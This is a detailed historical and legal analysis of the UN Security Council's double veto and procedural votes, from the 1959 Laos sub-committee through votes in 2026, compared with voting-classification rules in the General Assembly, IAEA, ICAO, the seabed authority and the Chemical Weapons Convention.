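France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a sub-committee of Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia to examine the statements made in the Council, receive others, make the inquiries it thought necessary, and report. The UN Security Council's *848th Meeting* (1959) records the debate on whether the proposal was procedural.

Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, argued that the sub-committee would be conducting an investigation, whatever the draft's sponsors called it. He said its members would consider a request for an emergency force and accusations that a state had committed aggression, and that the draft gave them "carte blanche". He asked whether they would concern themselves with water glasses, microphones and the seating of delegates. If not, he thought, they would be dealing with a question that had major political consequences, and paragraph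 4 of the San Francisco Statement made it subject to veto.

Sobolev also had two precedents. In September 1946, a veto had blocked a commission to investigate the Greek border. In August 1947, the Soviet Union had itself proposed a commission to supervise a Council decision on Indonesia, which received seven votes but failed because France, a permanent member, voted against it. The second case was particularly awkward for the Western powers because one of them had cast the veto.

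Ortona, the Italian president, wanted the Council to vote on the resolution first and then discuss whether it was procedural. Sobolev insisted on the opposite order and asked for the procedure in Part II. Ten members then voted that the resolution was procedural, and the Soviet Union voted that it was not. Ortona ruled that the resolution was procedural because it fell under Article 29, which is under the heading "Procedure". He added that the Council had always treated the creation of subsidiary organs as procedural, but both of Sobolev's examples showed that it had not.

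Sobolev protested that the ruling contradicted the Charter, the Council's practice and the Statement. He asked the other signatories whether they still accepted the Statement, and reminded them that a French president had applied it in 1948 and that a British delegate had said his government stood by it. His strongest argument was that the permanent members had already agreed on a method for handling such disagreements. They had promised to decide these questions unanimously, he argued, so if one of them took a different view, the others were bound to respect it.

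Armand Bérard of France did not answer directly. He said that each matter was a separate case and that this was a preliminary step that involved only Council members and did not prejudge later decisions. Sir Pierson Dixon of the United Kingdom said that his government stood by the Statement, but only in the cases to which it applied, and that "This is not one of them."

He later explained that the Council was creating a sub-committee of its own members, which paragraph 2 of the Statement allowed without a veto, and that Part II applied only where the Charter gave no guidance. He conceded that practice had not been entirely consistent but claimed that British practice had been. In 1947, when the Council appointed a sub-committee on incidents in the Corfu Channel, the United Kingdom voted even though it was a party to the dispute, because it considered the vote procedural. The Soviet delegate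 disagreed then too, but did not challenge the president's ruling and joined the discussion of who should serve.

The precedents do not settle the matter. The sub-committee on the Corfu Channel supports Dixon, while the Greek and Indonesian commissions support Sobolev. The Czechoslovak committee of 1948, which had almost the same task as the one for Laos, supports Sobolev most clearly. The distinction between an inquiry by Council members and an investigation by outsiders would separate some of these cases, but not the Czechoslovak one. Dixon recalled that Britain had thought that committee procedural at the time, but he did not mention that Britain had abstained when six members tried to overrule the Council's French president.

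Ortona closed the exchange by citing the Formosa vote as a more recent precedent than the one Sobolev had cited. In that vote, the Soviet Union had been one of the nine members that disregarded a permanent member's objection. Sobolev had called Ortona's ruling null and void, but the United Nations digest notes that nobody asked for a vote on the ruling. The Council adopted the resolution by ten votes to one. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet delegate declared the resolution illegal and not binding.

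| | Formosa, 1950 | Laos, 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Jebb (United Kingdom) | Ortona (Italy) |
| Vote on the resolution (yes–no–abstaining) | 7–3–1 | 10–1–0 |
| Vote on whether it was procedural | 9–1–1 | 10–1–0 |
| Permanent member voting that it was substantive | China | Soviet Union |
| Which vote came first | The resolution | The preliminary question |
| Vote to overrule the president | No votes cast | Nobody requested one |

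### Hammarskjöld's memorandum and the sub-committee's work

Two days later Hammarskjöld wrote a memorandum, also in *Laos 1959-1961*, that accepted the result but criticised how the Council had reached it. As Secretary-General he could not question the legality of a Council decision, but he might have to help carry it out, so he needed his own view of what it allowed.

He thought the Council had voted on the wrong question. A body created under Article 29 was clearly procedural, so the Council needed to decide only whether this sub-committee belonged under that article. In his view, the answer depended on the sub-committee's concrete tasks and how they fitted into the Council's proceedings, and neither a reference to the article nor careful wording could settle it.

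There was no difficulty if the tasks were clearly procedural, and citing Article 29 changed nothing if they were clearly substantive. The text on Laos was ambiguous, and for such cases Hammarskjöld proposed that the classification limit the mandate. Since the Council had created the sub-committee as a procedural body, the sub-committee had to interpret every doubtful phrase in its instructions as procedural. If it went further, it would exceed its powers. The Council's decision would remain legal, but the sub-committee would face serious charges, and people could fairly ask whether the sponsors had intended the ambiguity.

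This is a sensible answer to the danger that a majority will call a proposal procedural to avoid a veto and then use it for something else. If the procedural label also restricts what the new body may do, the majority gains less by choosing it. But Hammarskjöld named no one who could enforce the restriction. The sub-committee would interpret its own mandate and report to a Council in which ten of the eleven members had voted to create it.

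He also believed that the sponsors had missed their best argument. The agenda contained only the Secretary-General's report on the Laotian letter and no substantive item on Laos, and the sub-committee could help the Council decide whether to add one. He reasoned that setting up a body at that stage could only be procedural, so there was no ambiguity and Part II could not apply. This argument would have led to the same outcome without any uncertainty about the extent of the veto.

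Sobolev drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Hammarskjöld recorded the Soviet position on 15 September, after talks with Sobolev and Vasily Kuznetsov, in a note preserved in *Laos 1959-1961*. The Soviets held that, after hearing the report, the Council could either treat the item as finished or put a new, substantive item on its agenda, but that it had begun discussing the situation in Laos without doing either. They argued that this discussion was plainly not procedural, so the Council must have been acting under Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, and any committee it created would be conducting an investigation under Article 34.

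The Soviet reply is persuasive that the discussion was substantive, since the Council discussed much more than whether to add an item to the agenda. But that does not make every step the Council takes during such a discussion substantive. If it did, a permanent member could veto an adjournment once the debate had begun.

*Time* had described Sobolev's protests in the Council as a formality, and Moscow did have reason for restraint, since Nikita Khrushchev was about to visit the United States. In private, the Soviets were more troubled. Hammarskjöld understood that they objected most to the disregard of the 1954 Geneva agreements on Indochina, which had set up a separate commission for Laos, and to the treatment of the San Francisco Statement. They thought the Council had "openly flouted" the Statement, with unpredictable consequences.

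The sub-committee left for Laos within a week, with a team of about sixty. It reported in November that the information it had received did not clearly establish whether regular North Vietnamese troops had crossed the frontier. The sub-committee gave the Council facts and left the conclusions to it, which was close to the role Hammarskjöld had described. But it had travelled to Laos to gather evidence about an alleged aggression, which is hard to distinguish from "dispatching a commission of inquiry", one of the Statement's examples of an investigation. The sub-committee probably avoided a second argument about the veto more through its restraint than through the wording of its mandate.

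### What two cases can establish

The rulings show that a permanent member cannot always make a matter substantive by insisting that it is. In both cases the president disregarded a negative vote on the preliminary question, and the Council acted on his ruling. Both decisions took effect, which a government claiming an unlimited double veto would have to explain.

The two rulings do not prove that the preliminary question is itself procedural. Jebb and Ortona each argued that the Charter had already classified the proposal, leaving no real doubt for Part II to resolve. The United Kingdom affirmed the Statement in the same debate in which it supported Ortona's ruling. A permanent member could therefore accept both precedents and still claim a double veto over a matter that no article or list covers. The argument that the proposal was already classified fits the Formosa ruling fairly well,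 because the Statement lists invitations as procedural, although China had an argument about its own seat. It fits the Laos ruling less well, because the Statement also lists investigations as substantive.

The cases also do not show what majority can overrule a president. Nobody voted on the challenge in 1950, and the United Nations digest treats that result as inconclusive on whether the veto applies to such challenges. In 1959 there was no formal challenge. Legal opinion did not settle the wider preliminary question either. Leo Gross devoted an article to Laos and the double veto in 1960, but in 2005 Wouters and Ruys still found practice on the question by no means clear.

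Both precedents were also set in unusually easy political conditions. In each case, the objecting member had no support from any other permanent member, and at least nine members thought the matter procedural. Neither ruling imposed an obligation on the objector, which could boycott the proceedings or denounce the result. A ruling that declared sanctions procedural would rest on the same vote count, but the permanent member it bypassed could refuse to comply or leave the organisation.

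The size of the majority explains less than it seems to. If the United States had voted with China on the preliminary question in 1950, the result would have been eight to two with one abstention, the same as in the Spanish, Greek and Czechoslovak cases, where the proposals failed. Jebb could have made the same ruling, and his opponents would still have needed five more votes to overturn it. The earlier majorities lost because the president ruled against them or gave up his own ruling, and too few members were willing to use rule 30 to stop him.

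## Procedural votes since 1960

No permanent member appears to have attempted a double veto since 1959, when the Soviet Union failed to stop the sub-committee on Laos. The United Nations digest for September 1959 to August 1966 contains only one vote on the preliminary question, the one on Laos. The procedural votes since 2000 that Sievers and Daws describe include none. Between 1966 and 2000, the evidence is indirect. Security Council Report places such votes in the Council's "first several years". A 1998 UN working-group paper, archived by Global Policy Forum, still calls the double veto a practice, but its example comes from the Council's 49th meeting, in June 1946.

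Journalists also write "double veto" when two permanent members vote against the same resolution, so news reports can mislead on this point. Anadolu's September 2026 report *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* uses the phrase in this sense.

### Why the double veto fell out of use

Security Council Report explains that practice gradually settled which matters were procedural, which left fewer doubtful cases to dispute. Members also usually agree on agendas and invitations in private consultations before a meeting. Even in the early 1960s, according to the digest, the Council took about 100 of its 320 decisions without a vote. The rulings of 1950 and 1959 probably mattered too, since a permanent member that raised the preliminary question could no longer be sure that the president would treat its vote as a veto.

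The majority also made concessions on investigative bodies, which had caused much of the dispute. In October 2017 Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which investigated chemical attacks in Syria. In September 2026 the United States proposed extending the mandate of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu reports that eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and two abstained.

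The General Assembly's 1949 list, which the United States sponsored, classed the creation of subsidiary bodies as procedural. But in 2026 the United States accepted that its draft had failed, and said it would concentrate on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions list. The comparison with Laos is imperfect, because the Iran panel helped to enforce sanctions. Still, a permanent member does not need a double veto when everyone accepts that its ordinary veto applies.

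The double veto has fallen into disuse, but the law on it remains unsettled. On their website, The Procedure of the UN Security Council, Sievers and Daws discuss the double veto in connection with the choice of a Secretary-General, because some people believe a procedural vote could resolve a dispute over the selection process. A permanent member that feared losing control of the choice could raise the preliminary question and still cite the San Francisco Statement in support.

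### What is now procedural

The digest lists fifteen occasions between September 1960 and February 1966 on which the vote showed that a matter was procedural. Most concerned matters that nobody claimed were substantive, such as the agenda, the order of business, adjournments and invitations. In May 1964, for example, the Council invited South Vietnam despite a permanent member's negative vote, without repeating the arguments of 1950.

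The list also includes an August 1964 vote on a Soviet proposal to overrule a president's ruling about voting. The cases of 1950 and 1959 had left open whether the veto applies to challenges under rule 30. The 1964 vote suggests that it does not, but one vote is weak support for a general rule.

Members disagreed about whether the permanent members had to agree to an emergency session of the General Assembly. Under the Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, any seven Council members (now nine) could call the Assembly into session within 24 hours when a veto prevented the Council from acting. The Assembly could then recommend collective measures, including the use of force. On 17 September 1960 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on the Congo, and the United States proposed an emergency session at the same meeting. The Soviet delegate objected that the Charter required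 the permanent members to agree to such a session.

His objection had some merit, because the Assembly cannot change the Council's voting rules, and sending a crisis to a body that may recommend force is a serious political step of the kind the chain-of-events argument was meant to cover. But a request for a session obliges no state to act, and the Assembly's recommendations are not binding. In 1947 a Soviet double veto had defeated a very similar proposal, which would have asked the Assembly for recommendations on the Greek frontier. In 1960 the Council held no vote on the preliminary question, and resolution 157 passed by eight votes to two, with one abstention.

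Security Council Report now includes emergency sessions among the matters accepted in practice as procedural. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven Council members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Two days later, the members voted the same way on resolution 2623, which called an emergency session. It passed because the vote was procedural and Russia could not veto it.

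### The votes since 2000

Sievers and Daws list 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, with five in the 2000s, twelve in the 2010s and fifteen from 2020 onwards. They give the total for the 2010s as thirteen but describe only twelve cases. Their list omits the vote on resolution 2623, and at least three more votes followed in 2026, all on the agendas of meetings about Iran, so the total by early December 2026 was at least 36. It may be slightly higher, because Sievers and Daws list no vote from 2002, but Security Council Report does not include 2002 among the years without a procedural vote.

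| Subject of the vote | Votes | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the agenda | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Who may take part, and how | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Adjourning a meeting | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Order of voting on two drafts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Calling an emergency session | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 14 |

Votes on the agenda are the most common because adopting the agenda is the first business of every formal meeting. A member that objects to anything about a meeting can therefore try to stop it at that point, which Sievers and Daws call the "chokepoint".

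They also suggest that procedural votes may be becoming more common. The eight in 2024 were the most in any year on their list, but six of those came from a single dispute in the last week of March. Procedural votes were also more frequent in earlier decades. Security Council Report counts 160 from 1946 to 1991, or about three and a half a year, compared with about two and a half a year since 2014.

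Of the 22 proposals that passed, five were unanimous. At least one permanent member voted against each of the other 17, so the proposal would have failed if the veto had applied. Russia had asked for or proposed 11 of the 14 that failed, and no Russian proposal on the list passed.

The Council's arithmetic partly explains this. If France, the United Kingdom and the United States vote together, they need six of the ten elected members to pass a proposal, and four to block one by voting against it or abstaining. China and Russia need seven to pass one and five to block one. The permanent members oppose each other in these votes, and the elected members usually divide as well. Sievers and Daws point out that the split is therefore not between permanent and elected members.

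The Western permanent members can also lose procedural votes when they disagree. In February 2025 France and the United Kingdom wanted to postpone the vote on an American resolution about Ukraine by a day, and the United States opposed the delay. The motion received only six of the nine votes it needed, although either France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed the resolution itself. Sievers and Daws's figures for the vote on the motion account for only twelve of the fifteen members, so the number of abstentions is doubtful.

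### Finding nine votes

Supporters of the meetings on human rights in North Korea overcame China's objections by securing their majority in advance. In 2014 ten members asked for a meeting, and the Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. In each of the next three years nine members asked for a meeting, and the Council adopted the agenda with nine, nine and ten votes in favour. Security Council Report notes that a written request from nine members ensures that a procedural motion will pass.

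The margin was still thin in 2015 and 2016, when each meeting would have been blocked if one supporter had abstained. Half of the elected members leave the Council every year, so the sponsors had to rebuild their majority each time. After 2017 the Council held no formal meeting on the subject until August 2023, when nobody called for a vote. In June 2024 only four members requested the meeting, but twelve voted for it.

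In 2018 seven members asked for the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to brief the Council on Syria, and China and Russia objected. Eight members voted to adopt the agenda, four voted against and three abstained. The agenda fell one vote short of the nine it needed, so the meeting did not take place. Of the procedural votes Sievers and Daws list, this was the only one whose outcome they thought hard to predict.

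The practical effect was small, because the High Commissioner gave his briefing immediately afterwards at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal meeting that Council members can hold outside official proceedings. Later that year nine members requested a briefing by the head of a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar. Four members objected by letter six days before the meeting, but all nine still voted for the briefing and it went ahead.

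In March 2024 Russia asked for a meeting about the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. France and the United States objected that the meeting would not help to settle current problems in Kosovo. On 25 March three members voted for the agenda, none voted against, and twelve abstained, so the meeting did not take place. Russia then demanded votes on the agendas of four unrelated meetings, apparently in protest, and the Council adopted all four unanimously. On 28 March Russia tried again under a different agenda item. Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone now voted in favour, but the agenda still failed, with six votes in favour and nine abstentions.

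The Western powers had prevented a discussion without casting a negative vote. In 1945 the Soviet negotiator Golunsky held that the Council must put a matter on its agenda before discussing it, and the Council has followed this view in practice. No member can veto that step, but seven can prevent it by abstaining.

The result also depends on which side needs the nine votes. Rule 2 requires the president to call a meeting at any member's request, so one could argue that the meeting should continue unless nine members vote to stop it. Under that approach, both NATO meetings would have gone ahead. Opponents reached nine votes on only one of the fourteen proposals that have failed since 2000, so the other thirteen would have succeeded if blocking them had required nine votes and members had cast the same votes.

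Members have occasionally disagreed about how to word such a vote. In 2020 Russia, then president of the Council, wanted to invite José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons organisation, to speak about Syria. Three members supported the invitation, six opposed it and six abstained. The motion to invite him therefore failed, but a motion to exclude him would also have failed.

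### What the vote counts leave out

China and Russia deny that the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025 are in force. They say that the committee supervising them, the 1737 Committee, no longer exists and that the Council's agenda item on the subject lapsed on 18 October 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) recounts that the United States nevertheless used its presidency in March 2026 to convene a briefing under that item on the committee's work. Russia asked for a vote on the agenda, which the Council adopted by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The United Nations account of the meeting on 9 June and United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of the meeting in July, give the same result.

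In July the Russian delegate argued that the Council was violating its own decision, since resolution 2231 had taken the item off the agenda. This matters for the dispute over the sanctions, but it was a weak reason to cancel the meeting, because nine members can add an item to the agenda at any time. The agenda votes did not decide whether the sanctions were in force. In September the vote on the panel of experts was again eleven to two, with two abstentions, but this time the two negative votes were vetoes. Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, describes a further meeting held in October over the two countries' objections.

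China and Russia had more success where the Council works by consensus. They blocked its programme of work at the beginning of March and June. They also rejected the committee's draft reports, so there was no report to present at the June briefing. The committee did not approve the eight people nominated for its panel of experts, apparently because of the same opposition. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who should chair its committees in 2026. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months. Consensus lets any member block decisions, including the elected members, and none of this obstruction appears in a list of votes.

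The Council also holds procedural votes only at formal meetings, not in private consultations. It held none in the video meetings that replaced many formal ones during the pandemic, which may help explain why Sievers and Daws have no case from 2021. The record also leaves out proposals that sponsors abandon because they can find only eight supporters. Since members could predict nearly all the recorded results, many probably called for a vote to make their position public. The 22 successes and 14 failures therefore do not measure how often a member that wants a meeting or a speaker gets one.

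## How other bodies and treaties divide their decisions, 1946–2025

Article 27 does not say who decides whether a question is procedural or substantive, or by what majority. Several other treaties include a rule for classifying questions. Some let a simple majority decide, while others apply the stricter voting requirement whenever there is doubt. For a few sensitive decisions, negotiators have made the outcome automatic unless enough members vote to stop it.

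### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the United States representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) listed five violations that the treaty should punish, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. Baruch said of the Security Council's veto, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but added that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

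Baruch's main reason was that there would be too little time for a long debate about punishment. A state that seized a plant built for peaceful purposes might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

A year earlier, the United States had told the small states that it would not join the UN without a veto. A 1972 study for the US Congress describes how the change divided Washington. The groups led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which had drafted the technical plan Baruch built on, both opposed his clause on sanctions. They saw international control as a warning device. If a state seized a plant, the others would have about a year's warning before it had enough bombs to be a serious threat, and they could go to war. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and Truman approved his version.

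The drafters' view suggests that the veto mattered less than Baruch claimed, because a veto does not stop states from defending themselves. The Americans relied on this in a later memorandum. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an "armed attack", and they suggested that the treaty might define that term to include some preparations for an atomic attack. Other states could then have acted lawfully against a violator that had vetoed Council action. Removing the veto would mainly have added the Council's authority to order all members to help.

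In the same memorandum, the Americans sorted decisions into three groups. The authority would take administrative decisions itself. The Council would respond to serious violations without a veto. The Council would also enforce the authority's decisions on less serious matters, and the Americans proposed to treat this enforcement as procedural. This is a very broad use of the word, since making a state obey an order has little to do with how the Council runs its meetings.

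The United States argued that its plan left the unanimity principle intact because states would accept the arrangement freely. This answers the complaint that a permanent member would lose its veto against its will, but Article 27 governs votes in the Council whatever another treaty provides. If a permanent member promised not to use its veto and then broke the promise, its negative vote might still count.

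Baruch expected the authority to classify activities as dangerous or safe, because it would be the best-informed body in the field. He said the dividing line was "not hard and fast" and wanted it constantly re-examined. He did not specify what majority the classification would need, or who would decide whether a state's interference had been "wilful", although punishment would depend on that finding.

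Gromyko answered within days with a different plan. As he later described it in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), states would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. In July 1946 he rejected any proposal that would weaken the permanent members' unanimity "in any degree" on questions of peace and security.

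The Soviet position on voting then shifted. In the autumn, a Soviet resolution placed arms control "within the framework of the Security Council", which many delegates took to mean that the veto would also apply inside the control body. New Zealand's delegation warned that copying the Council's voting rules would make such a body powerless, according to its report, held by the National Library of New Zealand.

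Molotov replied on 4 December that the permanent members would have to agree before the Council reduced armaments or created control commissions. After that, the commissions would follow the Council's rules, and the unanimity rule would not apply to their work. He added that any attempt to prevent an inspection would violate the Council's decision. Sir Hartley Shawcross of the United Kingdom called this an important concession, according to a Gisborne Herald report preserved by Papers Past.

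The concession would have freed only the inspections themselves from the Soviet veto. The Soviet Union would still have had a veto over the commissions' rules, and so over what they could decide. It could also have vetoed the Council's response to a state that had turned inspectors away.

The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Another New Zealand report in the National Library of New Zealand quotes the Commission's recommendations on the veto. The first, that the unanimity rule "shall have no relation to the work of the international control agency", is close to what Molotov had told the Assembly. The Commission went further, recommending that no veto should protect a wilful violator from the punishments set out in the treaty. The two sides had therefore come close to agreeing about inspection,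 but not about punishment.

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control bodies follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations the US Congress study cites, thought the West should have asked which cases were appropriate. The negotiators could then have discussed the control body's powers, a less sensitive subject than the veto. The study attributes the missed opportunity to Baruch's inflexibility, although he had resigned in January 1947 and his successors could have asked.

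The record of the Soviet offer shows only that Moscow accepted majority decisions about inspection in principle, but never about sanctions. The Soviet Union accepted only periodic inspections and opposed stationing inspectors permanently, so the majority would have been voting in a weak agency. In 1948 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky objected to letting an agency punish violations by majority vote, because the United States could always count on the majority. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a University of Maryland document collection, notes that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

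The negotiations ended with an ordinary veto on 22 June 1948. Nine Council members voted for an American resolution on the Commission's reports, but the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it. The US State Department (1948) records that Canada then proposed merely sending the reports to the General Assembly. The Council agreed by nine votes to none, with the same two members abstaining.

### Aviation standards

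The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical rules for international flights. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of December 1944, came into force in April 1947. Under Article 52, most decisions of ICAO's governing Council need a majority of its members. Under Article 90, adopting an annex, which is a set of technical standards, "shall require the vote of two-thirds of the Council", or 24 votes in a Council of 36. The annex then takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, "unless in the meantime a majority of the contracting States register their disapproval". No state has a veto at either stage.

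A state that loses the vote does not have to follow the standard. Under Article 38, a government that finds it impracticable to comply, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference. Other states may refuse to recognise pilots' licences or airworthiness certificates that fall below the minimum standards. The exemption does not apply over the high seas, where Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air binding on everyone.

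The Chicago Convention has no general rule for disputes about which majority applies. Article 37 lists subjects suitable for standards and adds any other matter that concerns the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation, so the Council can call many things standards. This is less dangerous because a government that thinks the Council has presented a political decision as a technical one can file a difference and keep its own practice.

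States have used these rules for nineteen annexes containing thousands of standards. A dispute over Qatar raised the question of where technical matters end and political ones begin. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and in October Qatar complained to ICAO's Council under Article 84, which covers disputes about the convention. The four states replied that the real dispute concerned Qatar's alleged support for terrorism and was therefore not ICAO's business.

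The Council rejected this objection, and the four appealed to the International Court of Justice, as Article 84 allows. In July 2020 the Court held that the Council could hear the complaint, even though the disagreement about aviation arose within a wider political dispute.

Tsiang requested this kind of outside ruling over Formosa in 1950 and did not get it. The ruling settled the point authoritatively, but it came more than two and a half years after Qatar's complaint. The governments ended their dispute in January 2021, before ICAO's Council had decided the airspace question. A delay that long might be enough for a state that only wants to postpone a decision.

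### A simple majority decides: the General Assembly and the IAEA

The UN Charter does contain a rule for classifying General Assembly decisions. Article 18(2) requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, the admission, suspension and expulsion of members, and the budget. Article 18(3) leaves other questions to a simple majority, including "the determination of additional categories of questions to be decided by a two-thirds ...".

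The Charter fixes the majority for the vote on classification, which prevents the endless regress that is possible in the Council. A simple majority can add a category to the list but cannot remove one.

The hardest test was the dispute over who should represent China. In 1961 the Assembly decided by 61 votes to 34, with seven abstentions, that any proposal to change China's representation was an important question. In 1970 a proposal to seat the People's Republic received 51 votes in favour and 49 against, with 25 abstentions. It failed because the Assembly had just reaffirmed, by 66 votes to 52, that such a proposal needed a two-thirds majority.

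In 1971 the United States made a narrower proposal, that removing the Nationalist government was an important question. The Assembly rejected this by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. It then seated the People's Republic by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, which was more than the two-thirds majority that an important question would have required.

The rule worked in that the vote on classification decided the result in 1970 and every government abided by it. But most members did not vote on classification impartially; they voted for whichever majority would help their preferred government. The Americans argued that removing the Nationalists amounted to expelling a member, and expulsion is on the list, but a simple majority disagreed. A simple majority can therefore decide that a particular case falls outside the list, even though it cannot remove a category from it.

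The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, has a similar rule. Under Article VI of its Statute, the Board of Governors needs a two-thirds majority to decide the amount of the budget. It decides other questions "by a majority of those present and voting", including which additional questions should need two-thirds. The Board now has 35 members, and none has a veto. Since nearly all decisions need the same majority, members have had little reason to argue about which class a decision belongs to.

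Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board argue about whether a state's conduct amounts to "non-compliance". Under Article XII of the agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. A simple majority can therefore send a case to the Security Council, or avoid a referral by choosing a milder term. In November 2004 the Board expressed serious concern about undeclared nuclear experiments in South Korea but did not find non-compliance, so it made no report.

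The cases of Iran and Syria show what such a majority can achieve:

| Board decision | For–against–abstaining | China and Russia | Result in the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran not complying, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Abstained | None yet, because the Board postponed its report |
| Report Iran to the Council, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | In favour | Sanctions in December 2006 |
| Syria not complying, and report to the Council, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Against | No action |

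The vote on Syria would have failed if the Board had required a majority of all 35 members, since only 17 voted in favour. It passed because abstentions do not count. China and Russia could not prevent the finding, but the Security Council, where each has a veto, took no action on it.

Governments have repeatedly tested the IAEA's division of work, and it does what its drafters intended. The Board can establish that a state has broken its obligations even if a permanent member objects. Its own penalties are mild. It can cut off the agency's assistance and recommend that the General Conference of all members suspend the state by a two-thirds vote, but it depends on the Security Council for anything stronger.

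### The stricter rule applies in doubt: the seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Article 161 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave the Authority's 36-member Council four voting rules: a simple majority for questions of procedure, two-thirds for some questions of substance, three-quarters for others, and consensus for a few, including the adoption of mining regulations. The drafters assigned the Council's substantive powers to these classes by paragraph number instead of relying on a general description of each class.

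They also provided that if members disagree about which class a question belongs to, it falls into the one "requiring the higher or highest majority or consensus as the case may be". The Council can decide otherwise only "by the said majority or by consensus", so members who want an easier rule need enough support to meet the harder one.

Industrialised countries disliked much of the mining regime and feared that developing countries would outvote them. A 1994 agreement removed the two middle classes of decision. Unless the convention requires consensus, a substantive decision now needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting and must be "not opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers". A chamber is a group of Council members with a shared interest. Major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters each form a chamber with four seats, and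 the developing countries among the other members form a fourth chamber. Three states in the same four-member chamber can therefore block a decision.

The 1994 agreement did not repeal the classification rule. If "the said majority" now includes the condition about chambers, the same three states could first prevent the Council from treating a question as procedural and then block the proposal. This would be a kind of double veto that needs three governments instead of one.

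The negotiators reversed the vote for one important decision, the approval of a mining company's or government's plan of work. If the experts on the authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommend a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. A recommended plan therefore passes if even one chamber lacks a majority against it.

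The Council has used these rules mostly for exploration contracts, which it has approved by consensus. No chamber appears to have blocked a decision in a recorded vote, and no dispute appears to have depended on the classification rule. The hardest decision, the adoption of mining regulations, was still open at the end of 2025, although Nauru had triggered a two-year deadline for it in 2021. The United States, whose objections did much to shape the chambers, has never joined the convention, so the arrangement is also untested with the state that the negotiators most wanted to reassure.

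### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar rule for doubtful cases and a longer record of contested votes. Under Article VIII, its 41-member Executive Council decides questions of procedure by a majority of all members (21) and matters of substance by two-thirds of them (28). If members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, it is "treated as a matter of substance unless otherwise decided" by the majority required for substance. The Conference, where every party to the convention has a vote, follows the same rule but counts only members present and voting.

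The Chemical Weapons Convention has a special rule for challenge inspections, which a state can request at short notice anywhere on the territory of another state that it suspects of cheating. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within twelve hours "by a three-quarter majority of all its members", which takes 31 votes. The members must also consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the state making the request nor the state facing inspection may take part in the decision.

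Under Article IX, an inspection goes ahead if at least eleven members decline to vote against it. This is almost the opposite of the great powers' position in 1945, when they claimed that any one of them could stop an investigation. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a government would admit inspectors after such a vote, or whether 41 delegations could get instructions from their capitals in twelve hours.

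The convention also separates technical changes from political ones. Any party can veto an ordinary amendment by voting against it at the amendment conference. Article XV makes it easier to pass "administrative or technical" changes to the annexes. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the Conference decides whether the change is administrative or technical and whether to adopt it. It treats both questions as matters of substance, decided by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

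The drafters left less to argue about by classifying some changes in advance. Every change to the list of controlled chemicals follows the easier method, which can never be used to change the annex provisions on challenge inspections. In 2019 the parties used the easier method to add the Novichok nerve agents, a family of poisons used in Salisbury, England, the year before. After an objection, the matter went to the Conference, which adopted two proposals by consensus, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. This shows the method can work between hostile governments, but they had not disagreed about whether the change was technical.

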